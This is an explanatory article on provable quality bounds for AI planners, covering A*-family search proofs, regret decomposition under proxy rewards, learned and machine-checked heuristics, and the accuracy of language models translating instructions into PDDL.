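# Provable bounds on planning quality for AI agents under learned or underspecified goals

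## What a guarantee on a plan promises

In artificial intelligence, a planner is a program that takes a description of a situation, the available actions and a goal, and returns a plan, such as a route for a delivery van or the moves that solve a puzzle. For many problems, finding the best plan would take more computing time than anyone has. Researchers have therefore built planners that return a good plan along with a suboptimality bound, which is a proven limit on how much worse the plan can be than the best one.

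The classical proofs assume a goal that a program can check exactly, but many AI agents have no such goal. Theirs may be a score learned from human judgements, an engineer's formula, or an instruction that leaves much unsaid. A bound can still hold in these cases, but only relative to the goal the planner received. It does not measure how far the plan falls short of what people wanted, and that shortfall can be large even when the plan is optimal for the given goal.

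### States, actions and two ways to state a goal

A planning problem starts with a set of states, each a description of how things stand. In the 15-puzzle, a standard test for search programs, fifteen numbered tiles slide around a four-by-four tray, and each arrangement of the tiles is a state. Each state allows certain actions, and the transitions specify which state follows from each action or, when chance is involved, the probability of each possible next state. A fixed plan is a list of actions to carry out in order. If events can turn out in several ways, the planner needs a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state. A fixed plan is a simple case of a policy.

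A goal can be stated as a goal test, a rule that determines whether the task is finished in any given state. *New Results in Bounded-Suboptimal Search* formally defines the problem with six parts: the states, the initial state, a function that gives the successors of each state, a cost for each transition, the set of goal states, and a number w that limits how far from optimal the answer may be. A plan is a path from the initial state to any goal state, and its cost is the sum of its transition costs.

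The other way is to use a reward, a number the planner receives at each step and whose total it tries to maximise. LaValle (2020) notes in *Infinite-Horizon Problems* that most problems in stochastic control and AI specify no goal set, so no action ends the task. If the task runs forever, the totals tend to infinity and can't be used to tell good plans from bad ones. LaValle gives two solutions. Discounting multiplies the reward by a constant factor below 1 for each step that passes, so a reward of 1 per step with a factor of 0.9 adds up to 10. Averaging divides the total by the number of steps.

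The return of a policy is its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted where stated. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) consider a task with H steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, so every return lies between 0 and H. They judge a policy by its regret, which is the best policy's return minus the policy's own return.

### Kinds of guarantee

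The most common guarantee for problems with a goal test is that the plan's cost is at most w times the lowest possible cost. Researchers call algorithms with this property bounded-suboptimal, and recent work such as *Probabilistic Focal Search* (2026) still states its guarantee in this form. A program can prove this bound without knowing the optimal cost by using an admissible heuristic, an estimate of the remaining cost that never exceeds the true remaining cost. Suppose the heuristic value at the start is 50 and the program has found a plan with a cost of 60. The optimal cost is at least 50, so the plan's cost is at most 1.2 times the optimum.

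A user can set the ratio before the search or compute it afterwards. Weighted A*, the most popular algorithm of this type, takes the permitted ratio as an input. Many researchers believe its solutions are usually much better than this ratio guarantees. *Error Analysis and Correction for Weighted A*'s Suboptimality (Extended Version)* (2019) describes a second bound, which uses the cost of the finished solution and other facts available only after the search.

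An additive guarantee limits the difference between the plan's cost and the optimal cost, rather than their ratio. *Using Alternative Suboptimality Bounds in Heuristic Search* writes this limit as a constant, gamma. A ratio allows more extra moves as the best solution gets longer, while gamma allows the same number. For example, a ratio of 1.1 allows 5 extra moves when the best solution takes 50 and 50 extra when it takes 500, but a gamma of 5 allows 5 in both cases.

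A weaker guarantee holds only with high probability. Stern, Felner and Holte (2011), in *Probably Approximately Correct Heuristic Search*, call an algorithm probably approximately correct if, with probability greater than 1 − δ, its solution for a start state drawn at random from a fixed distribution costs at most (1 + ε) times the optimum. An ordinary ratio guarantee is the case δ = 0. To use the definition, they solved 1,000 random 15-puzzles optimally and recorded how far the true cost exceeded the heuristic estimate in each.

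In the earlier example, the heuristic value was 50 and the solution had cost 60. If the requirement is a factor of 1.1 with 90% confidence, the solution is good enough when the true optimum is at least 60/1.1, or about 1.09 times the heuristic value. More than 90% of the sampled puzzles met that condition, so the search can stop. With a solution of cost 70, the required multiple rises to 1.27, which most puzzles fall below, so the search must continue. In the experiments, accepting a 5% chance of failure cut search effort by a factor of about three. However, the confidence level applies only to puzzles drawn the same way as the sample, not to start states from other sources, and the method requires solving many instances optimally beforehand.

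When the reward is uncertain, a planner can work with a set of candidate rewards. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) sets out the corresponding guarantee, worst-case regret, which is the policy's largest regret under any reward in the set. If the set contains two rewards, and a policy earns 6 out of a possible 10 under one and 9 out of a possible 9 under the other, its worst-case regret is 4. Choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case regret is called minimising maximum regret, or "minimax regret".

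All of these definitions compare a plan with "the best", so a guarantee depends on which policies are included in the comparison. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) study tools such as clinical decision aids that learn from full records but may not have access to some variables, such as socioeconomic ones, once in use. Their bound on regret relative to the best policy with full information includes a gap that no amount of data removes. The gap disappears if the tool is instead compared with the best policy that uses only the permitted variables.

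### Why ratios suit costs but not rewards

Suppose the best plan has a return of 10 and the chosen plan has a return of 8, so the ratio is 0.8 and the gap is 2. Adding 90 to every plan's return changes the returns to 100 and 98 and raises the ratio to 0.98, but the gap is still 2, and the plans have the same ranking and consequences as before.

Ausiello and Paschos (2005), in *Differential approximation*, describe the ordinary ratio as "unstable under affine transformations of the objective function", that is, under shifting and rescaling. Their main example compares two problems on networks. A vertex cover is a set of points that touches every link, and the points left over form an independent set, in which no two points share a link. The size of the independent set is the total number of points minus the size of the cover, so finding the smallest cover also finds the largest independent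 set. Yet a simple algorithm guarantees a cover at most twice the minimum size, while no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the largest independent set, unless a standard conjecture of complexity theory is false.

Costs mostly avoid this difficulty because they have a meaningful zero. Adding 90 to the cost of a 60-move plan would count moves that nobody makes. A learned reward has no meaningful zero. A reward model is a scoring function learned from data such as human comparisons, typically pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. Under the usual statistical model, named after Bradley and Terry, the probability that a judge prefers one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that adding the same constant to every score therefore leaves these probabilities unchanged.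 Scores of 10 and 8 imply that the judge prefers the first item about 88% of the time, and so do scores of 100 and 98, so the ratio between two scores has no meaning here.

The shift has to apply to whole plans, though. If a task can end early, adding 1 to the reward of every step favours long plans over short ones and may change which plan is best.

A gap depends on the unit, so a regret of 2 in dollars becomes 200 in cents. A regret bound therefore means little without the range of possible returns, such as the 0 to H of Jin and colleagues. Ausiello and Paschos survey the differential ratio, which does not change under shifting or rescaling. It gives the chosen plan's position on a scale from the worst value (0) to the best (1). If the worst plan in the example has a value of 2, the chosen plan scores (8 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.75. After the shift, it scores (98 − 92)/(100 − 92), which is also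 0.75. However, calculating the ratio requires knowing the worst value. For the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities, the worst solution is the longest tour, and finding it is as hard as the original problem. For rewards, the gap is therefore the more practical measure, with the range stated alongside.

### Splitting regret into three terms

Call the scoring that the people concerned want maximised the true reward. The planner usually has no access to it and maximises a proxy reward, a learned or written scoring, in its place. Write T for the return of a policy under the true reward and P for its return under the proxy. Let "best" be the policy with the highest T, and "chosen" the policy that the planner returns. The regret is T(best) − T(chosen). Adding and subtracting P(best) and P(chosen) gives

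regret = [T(best) − P(best)] + [P(best) − P(chosen)] + [P(chosen) − T(chosen)].

This is an identity, so it holds exactly for any proxy. The first bracket is the amount by which the proxy undervalues the best policy, and the last is the amount by which it overvalues the chosen one. Only the middle bracket compares two policies by their proxy returns. Since P(best) cannot exceed the highest proxy return of any policy, the middle bracket is at most that highest return minus P(chosen). This difference is the planning error, the loss in proxy return caused by imperfect search.

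An example with three plans illustrates the terms. Plan A has a true value of 10 and a proxy value of 9, plan B has 8 for both, and plan C has a true value of 2 and a proxy value of 11.

| Plan chosen | True value | Proxy value | Planning error | First term | Middle term | Last term | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 11 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 9 | 8 |

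A perfect planner chooses C because it has the highest proxy value, 11. Its planning error is zero, but its regret is 8, which is 1 − 2 + 9 in the identity. A sloppy planner that stops at B has the largest planning error of the three but a regret of only 2. A search guarantee bounds the fourth column of the table, and therefore the middle term of the identity. Perfect search makes that term zero or negative but does not bound the other two.

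*Active Feature Acquisition With Incomplete Training Data* (2026) uses this split in a proof about programs that decide which measurements to take before they commit to an answer. The planner is optimal for its own estimates, so the middle term is at most zero. Each outer term is at most ε/2, so the regret is at most ε. The proof relies on the strong condition that the limit on estimation error holds for every deterministic policy. A small average error would not be enough, because the planner might choose a policy with a large error.

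Jin and colleagues explain why the last term is usually the hard one when the planner learns from a fixed set of past data. The best policy does not depend on those data, so in the simplest case, a single choice among several actions, the errors in the first term average out to zero if the estimates are right on average. The chosen policy does depend on the data, because the planner picked it for its high estimate. If ten actions are all worth exactly 0 and each is tried once, with random noise of standard deviation 1, each estimate is unbiased. But the planner takes the action with the highest estimate, which will be about 1.5 on average.

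Overvaluing a plan and undervaluing it therefore affect regret very differently. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) proves a regret bound that makes this difference precise. The bound stays small despite undervaluation as long as at least one reasonable choice has a fair score, but a single large overestimate anywhere can make it large. In the three-plan example, if the proxy undervalued C by 9 instead of overvaluing it by 9, C would score −7, a perfect planner would take A, and the regret would be zero.

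### Three ways for the proxy to be wrong

The 11 that plan C receives could have come about in quite different ways, and the remedy depends on which.

It could be a learning error, perhaps because people compared only a few plans resembling C and the reward model extrapolated badly. More comparisons of such plans would bring the 11 down towards 2, but the planning method would still matter. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves that a planner can fail if it fits the reward that makes the recorded choices most probable and then simply maximises it. The paper also shows that a pessimistic planner, which marks down options that the data leave uncertain, comes close to the best achievable rate under an assumption about what the comparisons cover.

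The reward could also omit something. Suppose a delivery company scores routes by time and fuel, and C is a fast route that takes lorries past a hospital at night. The score of 11 is then accurate for time and fuel. More data on time and fuel will confirm it, and the last term of the identity will stay at 9 until somebody adds the missing concern to the reward. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* makes a similar distinction when it asks whether a learning method would reach a good reward function if it ran for ever, and which errors would persist if not. Methods based on human feedback assume that people's labels reflect the underlying reward apart from noise of a particular form. If the labels systematically leave out a concern, that assumption fails, and collecting more of the same labels does not correct the error.

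The third possibility is that the goal is still undecided. A manager asks for "a sensible route" but has not decided how much the noise matters. C is worth 2 on one reading and 11 on another, so there is not yet a single true reward to put into the identity. The planner can ask the manager, or it can choose a policy whose worst-case regret over the candidate readings is small. That regret bound holds whichever candidate turns out to be right, but it does not apply to a reward outside the set.

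## Search with a known goal test

Most planners with a proven quality ratio are variants of A*, a search algorithm that Hart, Nilsson and Raphael published in 1968. A* finds the path with the lowest total weight from a start state to any state that passes the goal test, and its variants give up some plan quality for speed. The proofs for these variants all use the same fact about the states that the program has reached but not yet explored.

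### A* and its lower bound

For each state it has reached, A* stores the cost g of the best path found so far, a heuristic estimate h of the remaining cost, and a pointer to the previous state on that path. The sum f = g + h estimates the cost of a complete plan through that state. A* keeps each state on an open list until it expands the state by generating every state that a single action leads to. It then moves the expanded state to a closed list.

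At each step, the program removes the state with the lowest f from the open list. If this state passes the goal test, the search stops and the pointers give the plan. Otherwise, the program expands it. *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\** (Futuhi and Sturtevant, 2025) describes how the program handles each successor. It adds a new state to the open list. If the state is already open and the latest path gives it a lower g, the program updates its g and pointer. If the state is closed and the latest path gives it a lower g, the program returns it to the open list.

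Suppose a van has to get from S to G. The route through A costs 3 + 9 = 12 and the route through B costs 5 + 5 = 10, so the best plan costs 10.

| State | g | h | True remaining cost | g + h | g + 2h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| A | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| G, through A | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| G, through B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A* expands S and then A, which puts G on the open list with an f of 12. B has an f of 10, so A* expands B next, finds a path to G with cost 10 and returns that plan. If it had stopped when it first reached G, it would have returned the plan with cost 12.

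Ruml's *Suboptimal Heuristic Search* gives the key lemma that, with an admissible heuristic, the lowest f on the open list is a lower bound on the cost of every plan. Any optimal path from the start to a goal passes through a node on the open list. At that node, g is the exact cost so far and h is at most the true remaining cost, so f is at most the optimal cost, and the lowest f on the list can be no larger. When A* picks a goal state, that state has the lowest f and an h of zero, so the plan costs no more than the optimum.

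To guarantee an optimal plan, A* must expand every state whose f is below the optimal cost. *Planning Algorithms* notes that time and memory use can grow exponentially.

### Weighted A* and the proof of its ratio

Weighted A* changes only the order of expansion. It sorts the open list by g + W·h, with a weight W of at least 1, so it expands states that look close to the goal sooner. With W = 2 in the example, the program expands S, which puts A on the list at 9 and B at 15. It then expands A, which adds G at 12. Since 12 is below 15, it takes G next and stops with a plan of cost 12, without expanding B.

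To prove the ratio, write C for the cost of the returned plan, C* for the optimal cost and h* for the true remaining cost. At the moment when the program takes the goal off the open list, some state n on an optimal path is still open with its exact g. Then

C ≤ g(n) + W·h(n) ≤ g(n) + W·h*(n) ≤ W·(g(n) + h*(n)) = W·C*.

The first step holds because the program selected the goal ahead of n, and the second because the heuristic is admissible. The third step multiplies g(n) by W, which cannot reduce it when costs are nonnegative. The last step holds because n lies on an optimal path. In the example, n is B and the chain is 12 ≤ 15 ≤ 15 ≤ 20.

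The true ratio there is 1.2, well inside the guaranteed 2. *Error Analysis and Correction for Weighted A*'s Suboptimality (Extended Version)* traces part of this slack to the third step, which has no purpose except to simplify the algebra. Leaving g(n) unmultiplied gives the after-the-fact bound

C/C* ≤ C·W / (F + (W − 1)·g_min),

where F is the highest value that the lowest weighted score on the open list reached during the search, and g_min is the smallest g on the list at that time. In the paper's example, W is 10, the plan costs 22 and the optimum is 20. F is 182 and g_min is 0, so the bound is 220/182, or about 1.2. If the heuristic is also consistent, meaning that it never drops by more than the cost of the action taken, a simpler bound is at least as tight: C divided by the lowest f on the open list at the end. For the van this is 12/10, exactly the true ratio.

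The same paper measured the slack on 568 problems from planning competitions. With five of the six heuristics, the median plan was optimal at every weight from 1.2 to 16, and at a weight of 16 no plan cost more than four times the optimum. The sample contains only problems that the program solved within the time limit with every weight and heuristic, so the results might be worse on harder problems.

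The proof also depends on expanding states in strict order. *Best-First Heuristic Search for Multicore Machines* (2014) points out that the program no longer follows this order exactly when several processors expand states at once. The first inequality then fails, so a parallel version must expand or rule out all the remaining states before the ratio is guaranteed.

### Focal search

Focal search, which Pearl and Kim introduced in 1982, avoids this dependence on a single ordering. It sorts the open list by the unweighted f, and f_min is the lowest value on that list. A second list, FOCAL, contains the open states whose f is at most w·f_min. The program may pick from FOCAL by any rule, such as the fewest estimated steps to a goal, and it stops when it picks a goal state. Since h is zero at a goal, the plan's cost equals the goal state's f, which is at most w·f_min and therefore at most w·C*.

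With w = 1.2, the van's program expands S and then A. The open list now holds B at 10 and G at 12, so f_min is 10 and the limit is 12. G is eligible, and if the program chooses the eligible state nearest the goal, it returns the plan of cost 12. With w = 1.1, the limit is 11, so G is not eligible, and the program expands B and finds the plan of cost 10.

The limit can slow a search. *Probabilistic Focal Search* proves that focal search cannot return any plan while f_min is below C*/w, and the picking rule may leave f_min unchanged for thousands of expansions. The paper's method follows the usual rule with probability p and otherwise expands the state with the lowest f. That state is always eligible, so the ratio still holds. With p = 0.7, the success rate on 100 standard 15-puzzles across seven values of w rose from 44.3% to 83.6%. On one hard puzzle, expansions fell from 444,774 to 43,972.

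The change did not always help. In one pancake-sorting problem, where the aim is to order a stack by flipping its top part, the limit was 122.5 from the start, above the plan's cost of 117. Ordinary focal search needed 147 expansions and the new version needed 177. Differences are also smaller across general planning benchmarks. Ruml reports that, on 1,652 competition tasks at a ratio of 1.5, weighted A* solved 995 and the best of five more elaborate algorithms solved 1,025.

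### Certificates before the search ends

*Accelerating Focal Search in Multi-Agent Path Finding with Tighter Lower Bounds* (2025) describes focal search as returning a plan and a lower bound. An anytime search, which produces a first plan quickly and then keeps improving it, can report both whenever someone interrupts it.

Suppose the best plan so far costs 120 and the lowest f on the open list is 100. No plan can cost less than 100, so the current plan costs at most 1.2 times the optimum and at most 20 more than it. The program can discard every open state with an f of 120 or more, since none of them leads to a cheaper plan. If the lower bound rises to 110, the current plan is guaranteed to cost at most about 1.09 times the optimum. Finding a plan of cost 112 would reduce that ratio to about 1.02. When the best plan's cost equals the lower bound, the plan is optimal.

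*Lazy Incremental Search for Efficient Replanning with Bounded Suboptimality Guarantees* (2022) reports, from earlier work, that once a search has found a plan of cost 120, looking next for any plan below a fixed cost is more efficient than looking for one within a tighter suboptimality ratio. The choice of which states to explore also matters. On 234 medium-sized instances of a touring problem, the anytime version of *Probabilistic Focal Search* solved 189, while ordinary anytime focal search solved 82.

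Anyone can check the plan's cost of 120 by adding up the costs of its actions. The lower bound of 100 is harder to check because it covers plans that nobody has seen, and it depends entirely on the heuristic.

### What the proof assumes

The van's plan through A costs 12, and the lower bound of 10 certifies that this is at most 1.2 times the optimum. This certificate assumes that the map is correct. If the map omits a direct road from S to G with a cost of 4, the plan costs three times the optimum. If the road from A to G does not exist, the van cannot carry out the plan.

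Wrong costs cause a similar problem. If the road from A to G really costs 27, the plan costs 30 and the true ratio is 3. Small errors are less serious. If every true cost is within 10% of the cost on the map, the ratio grows by a factor of at most 1.1/0.9, from 1.2 to about 1.47. Negative costs would invalidate the proof for weighted A*, since multiplying a negative g by W makes it smaller.

The goal test might check that the van has reached G when the customer wanted a signature for the parcel. The plan's cost would then be at most 1.2 times the minimum for reaching G, but no bound of this kind would account for the missing signature. This is a particular concern when a language model translates someone's instruction into a formal goal.

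In all these cases the certificate remains true of the map, costs and test that the planner received. An inadmissible heuristic can make it false even for those inputs. Suppose h(B) is 8, although the true remaining cost is 5. A* then gives B an f of 13, selects G first because its f is 12, and returns the plan through A as optimal. The lowest f on the list is 12, so the plan's apparent ratio is 1. The plan through B costs only 10, so the true ratio is 1.2.

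### Learned heuristics

Programmers usually obtain admissible heuristics by simplifying the problem. For the Rubik's Cube, they can ignore everything except the eight corner pieces and build a table, called a pattern database, of the minimum number of moves needed to solve the corners from every position. Solving the whole cube also solves the corners, so the stored number never exceeds the number of moves the whole cube requires.

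A neural network trained on examples can give more accurate estimates, but some are too high and others too low, even when the training data are admissible. *On Using Admissible Bounds for Learning Forward Search Heuristics* (2023) argues that a network trained to match an admissible heuristic by minimising squared error becomes only a noisy, inadmissible copy of it.

Focal search can use a neural network to guide planning while keeping a proven bound on the plan's suboptimality ratio. An admissible heuristic determines which states are eligible for expansion, and the network chooses among them. Poor choices can slow the search, but the plan it returns still satisfies the bound.

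Futuhi and Sturtevant bound the loss when the network has to supply h itself. They prove that if A* may reopen closed states, its plan exceeds the optimal cost by at most the largest overestimate at any state on an optimal path. As in the earlier proof, some state n on the optimal path is open when A* selects the goal, so C ≤ g(n) + h(n), which equals C* plus the error h(n) − h*(n). In the van example, the error at B was 3 and the loss was 2. With an error of 1, B would have had an f of 11, and A* would have found the best plan.

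Futuhi and Sturtevant also trained networks to reproduce pattern databases, penalizing overestimates more heavily than underestimates. For a database covering seven edge pieces, standard training produced overestimates in 1.4% of positions. The new penalty reduced this to about 0.002%, or roughly 10,000 of 511 million positions. A conventionally compressed table of similar size had no overestimates, because it keeps the lowest value in each group of positions, but its average estimate was 6.83 moves, compared with 7.45 for the network. The network therefore guides the search better, but it lacks the table's guarantee of never overestimating.

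#### Bounds estimated from samples

Since nobody knows the optimal paths for most start states, a practical bound has to estimate the overestimates from a sample. Futuhi and Sturtevant prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected excess cost is at most the average of the largest overestimates on N sampled problems, plus a term of order

H·√((n + log(1/δ))/N),

where n is the number of states and H is the largest possible overestimate. The basic bound in *Sample Complexity of Learning Heuristic Functions for Greedy-Best-First and A* Search* (2022) has n² in place of n. Even the improved version is demanding. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the extra term falls below one move only when N exceeds H²·n, which means more samples than there are states. For a neural network, they replace n with a quantity that depends mainly on the network's depth and number of weights, so the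 bound can be useful in much larger problems.

The probably approximately correct search of the previous section works with individual solutions and also does not require an admissible heuristic. In *Search-aware conditions for probably approximately correct heuristic search*, Stern, Felner and Holte (2012) added stopping rules that use what the program learns during the search. The bound on expected excess cost, like the confidence level in probably approximately correct search, holds only for the sampled distribution, and a rare problem can have a large excess even when the average is 0.1 moves.

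### LeanPlan and machine-checked heuristics

A proof that a heuristic is admissible rules out overestimates in every state, including those a sample missed. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, October 2026) uses an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to write both the heuristic and the proof in Lean 4, a language for programs and mathematical proofs. The agent does this for one domain at a time, where a domain is a family of tasks with the same kinds of objects and actions. Lean's kernel, a small program, then checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the model's claim that it is correct.

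The agent has to prove that the heuristic is zero at every goal state and that no action lowers it by more than the action's cost. The heuristic's value at the start then cannot exceed the total cost of any plan that reaches a goal, because the plan's actions must bring that value to zero.

In the Miconic domain, a lift carries passengers between floors. The heuristic counts two actions for each waiting passenger, one for each passenger on board, and one for each floor the lift still has to visit. If the lift is at floor 1 and a single passenger wants to go from floor 2 to floor 3, the estimate is 2 + 0 + 2 = 4. The best plan also has four actions: move, board, move, leave. Boarding lowers the count for that passenger from two to one and doesn't change the floor count, and a move reaches at most one required floor, so no action reduces the estimate by more than one.

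Each proof relies on explicit assumptions about the tasks, and LeanPlan checks those assumptions before it searches. These checks exposed an error in a competition task called Floortile, where robots paint floor tiles. Its initial state listed one tile as both clear and occupied by a robot, so a second robot could move onto it. An ordinary optimal planner would have accepted the task and might have returned an optimal plan for a physically impossible initial state.

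Pereira and colleagues compared LeanPlan with Scorpion, a leading general-purpose optimal planner, on ten competition domains and three new ones that could not have appeared in public training data. Each planner had 300 seconds per task. LeanPlan solved 281 of the 900 competition tasks and Scorpion solved 221. On the 270 new tasks, they solved 67 and 51. Much of LeanPlan's lead on the competition tasks came from Spanner, where it solved 72 tasks and Scorpion solved 30. In this domain a worker can run out of usable tools, and LeanPlan's heuristic detects this early. Without Spanner, the competition totals were 209 and 191. Scorpion was ahead in four of the ten competition domains.

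LeanPlan used knowledge that Scorpion does not have. Its agent spent about 70 minutes and $17 on each domain, with training tasks to practise on, while Scorpion derives its heuristics from the description of each task. The agent ran only once per domain. Without useful heuristics, the two planners solved 162 and 166 tasks, so LeanPlan's advantage comes from its heuristics and not from a faster search. Planners that solved the same task found plans of equal cost, so the proofs gave more assurance about the plans but did not lower their cost.

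LeanPlan handles only deterministic tasks in which every action costs 1. It rejected three test tasks that violated a heuristic's assumptions, and it does not prove that a task has no solution. Its guarantee also relies on Lean's kernel and compiler, the program that reads the task description, and the formal definition of that description's meaning. Pereira and colleagues warn that an inaccurate description can still produce plans that are unsafe or suboptimal in the real system.

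### Collecting reward instead of reaching a goal

Under a goal test, all acceptable outcomes count as equally good apart from their cost. Often, though, a planner cannot achieve everything and has to choose. In oversubscription planning, as *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (2022) defines it, each state has a utility, and the planner looks for the highest utility it can reach within a cost limit. In one example, the budget allows a picture of only one of two locations, so the best plan ignores the other. Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya (2026), in *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions*, study how to adapt a finished plan to a smaller budget. The planner has to delete actions from the plan, keep the rest in order and preserve as much utility as possible. Even this restricted problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

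The search can no longer stop at the first acceptable state, because another state may be worth more. To rule that out, it needs an upper bound on the reward still obtainable from each open state within the remaining budget. *Automated Tactical Decision Planning Model with Strategic Values Guidance for Local Action-Value-Ambiguity* (2018) states this requirement for branch-and-bound, a search that discards any branch whose upper bound is no better than the best plan so far. An estimate of remaining reward must therefore never be too low, whereas an estimate of remaining cost must never be too high.

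Suppose a van has 10 hours to deliver up to three parcels. Parcel P is worth 50 and takes 6 hours, Q is worth 40 and takes 5, and R is worth 30 and takes 4. The program first finds the plan Q and R, worth 70. To get an upper bound, it takes the value of the parcels already chosen and adds the value of every remaining parcel that would fit by itself in the time left. At the start, each of the three would fit by itself, so the bound is 120 and the plan could be 50 short of the best. The program then considers plans with and without P separately. With P, the van has 4 hours left, only R fits, and the bound is 80. Without P, the bound is 70. No plan can be worth more than 80, so the possible shortfall is 10. Exploring the branch with P yields a plan worth exactly 80, which is therefore optimal. If the program had relied on a learned estimate that put the branch with P at 65, it would have discarded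 that branch and certified 70 as the best.

Net-benefit planning has no budget and scores a plan by its reward minus its cost. If a task offers a fixed list of rewards, each available once, a planner can turn this into an ordinary cost problem by adding the value of every uncollected reward to the plan's cost. If the rewards total 100, this combined cost always equals 100 minus the net benefit, so the same plan is best in both problems. But a guaranteed ratio for the combined cost does not guarantee the same ratio for net benefit. If the best net benefit is 40, the lowest combined cost is 60. A guaranteed ratio of 1.5 allows a combined cost of 90, which leaves a net benefit of 10, a quarter of the best.

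When a plan can collect rewards repeatedly, an upper bound also requires a horizon or a discount. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1. With a fixed number of steps, the remaining reward is at most the number of steps left. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no final step, the steps after the first 20 add at most 0.9²⁰ × 10, or about 1.2. If the best 20-step plan earns 7, no plan of any length can earn more than about 8.2. Without a horizon or a discount, the possible future reward is infinite, and the program can never rule out an unexplored branch. In many problems even 20 steps are too many to search completely, so planners look a few steps ahead and estimate the rest.

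These upper bounds use the values that somebody entered for the parcels. Suppose P's customer has moved away and the delivery is really worth 10. The certified plan, P and R, then has a true value of 40, while Q and R would have been worth 70. As with plan C in the previous section, the planning error is zero but the regret is positive, in this case 30. Searching longer or machine-checking the upper bound would not change the plan.

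Utility values for goals may also be unavailable. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) separates hard goals, which every plan must meet, from soft goals, which a plan may leave out. It assigns no utility to the soft goals, on the assumption that users' preferences among them are difficult to elicit and do not fit a utility function. A planner can still prove that a plan meets the hard goals within the budget, but without a utility function there is no optimum against which to measure how far the plan falls short on the soft goals.

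## Goals written in words and translated into formal goals

The guarantees described so far assume that the planner already has a formal goal. Most people state their goals in ordinary language, and writing them formally takes training. Some systems use a large language model to translate the instruction into a formal problem, which a classical planner then solves. Any proof about the plan applies to the problem as translated.

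Language models can also write plans directly, but those plans are produced without a search and come with no bound on their cost. Earlier models were also unreliable planners. Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, tested nine of them on 93 problems already written in a formal language. The best two solved 63.4%, while Fast Downward, a widely used classical planner, solved all but two.

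### From an instruction to a formal problem

The standard formal language is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which splits a problem into two files. The domain file lists the facts that can hold, the actions, and each action's conditions and effects. The problem file gives the objects, the initial state, the goal and sometimes a metric to minimise or maximise. Often an expert has already written the domain file, and the language model writes only the problem file.

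*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a rover is told to take a soil sample at waypoint 2, send the result to the lander, keep track of its energy and "minimize the recharge counter". GPT-4.1-mini wrote a problem file with the right waypoints, 100 units of energy, a recharge counter at zero and the goal of communicating the soil data, but it left out the metric for minimizing the counter. The file parses, and a planner can find a plan that reaches the goal. The language model, called a second time as a critic, compared the file with the instruction and accepted the file.

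Without a metric, an optimal planner usually minimises the number of actions. Suppose that, on a larger map, the shortest plan has 8 actions and recharges twice, while a plan with 10 actions never recharges. The planner returns the 8-action plan and correctly proves that no plan is shorter. But the instruction was to keep recharges low, and the returned plan has 2 recharges while the best plan has 0, so its recharge count is not within any finite factor of the optimum.

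### How often the translation is right

To measure such errors, researchers need a test of whether two files state the same problem. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) defines two problems as equivalent if a one-to-one renaming of their facts makes the states, the initial state, the goal states and the actions identical. Its program first adds to each goal every fact that the goal implies. With two blocks, for instance, the goal "A is on B" implies that B is on the table, A has nothing on top and the robot's hand is empty, so a file that lists all four facts is equivalent to one that lists only the first. Equivalent problems have the same plans apart from names, so a proof that a plan is optimal for one also holds for the other.

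Zuo and colleagues found that 96.1% of GPT-4o's files parsed and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were equivalent to the reference file. Rosa and colleagues tested newer models and added stricter automatic checks, including the critic. The table shows results from Zuo and colleagues (first row) and Rosa and colleagues (remaining rows), all without a worked example in the prompt.

| Model | Kind of problem | Passed the automatic checks | Matched the reference |
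|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Classical | 94.4% | 24.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Classical | 100% | 93.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Classical | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | With time or numbers | 98.3% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | With time or numbers | 93.3% | 25.0% |

The improvement on classical problems is large, but the rows are not quite comparable. GPT-4o had one attempt at each problem in a large test set, and many of its errors came from adding object types that the domain did not use. The newer models had up to three attempts at each of about 60 problems.

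The last two rows use a much stricter test, in which the objects, initial facts, goal facts and metric must all match the reference after renaming. A harmless extra fact counts as a mismatch, so the 6.7% is a lower bound on the share of correct files. On three classical domains scored the same way, one worked example raised GPT-5.5's match rate from 66.7% to 98.3%, which suggests that many of its mismatches were differences in convention. Opus 4.7 stayed at about two thirds even with an example.

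Most of these benchmarks also start from a formal file and generate the English from it. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), which tests agents that see only English, does the same and keeps the exact names of objects and actions. The English therefore contains everything needed for the formal file, unlike many real instructions.

Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six language models from 2025 on 90 goals that people had first written in words. The writers were employees of a video game testing company, and most had no experience with PDDL. The domain files could express only half of the goals. The models had to translate those and reject the rest, and they were right 92% to 96% of the time.

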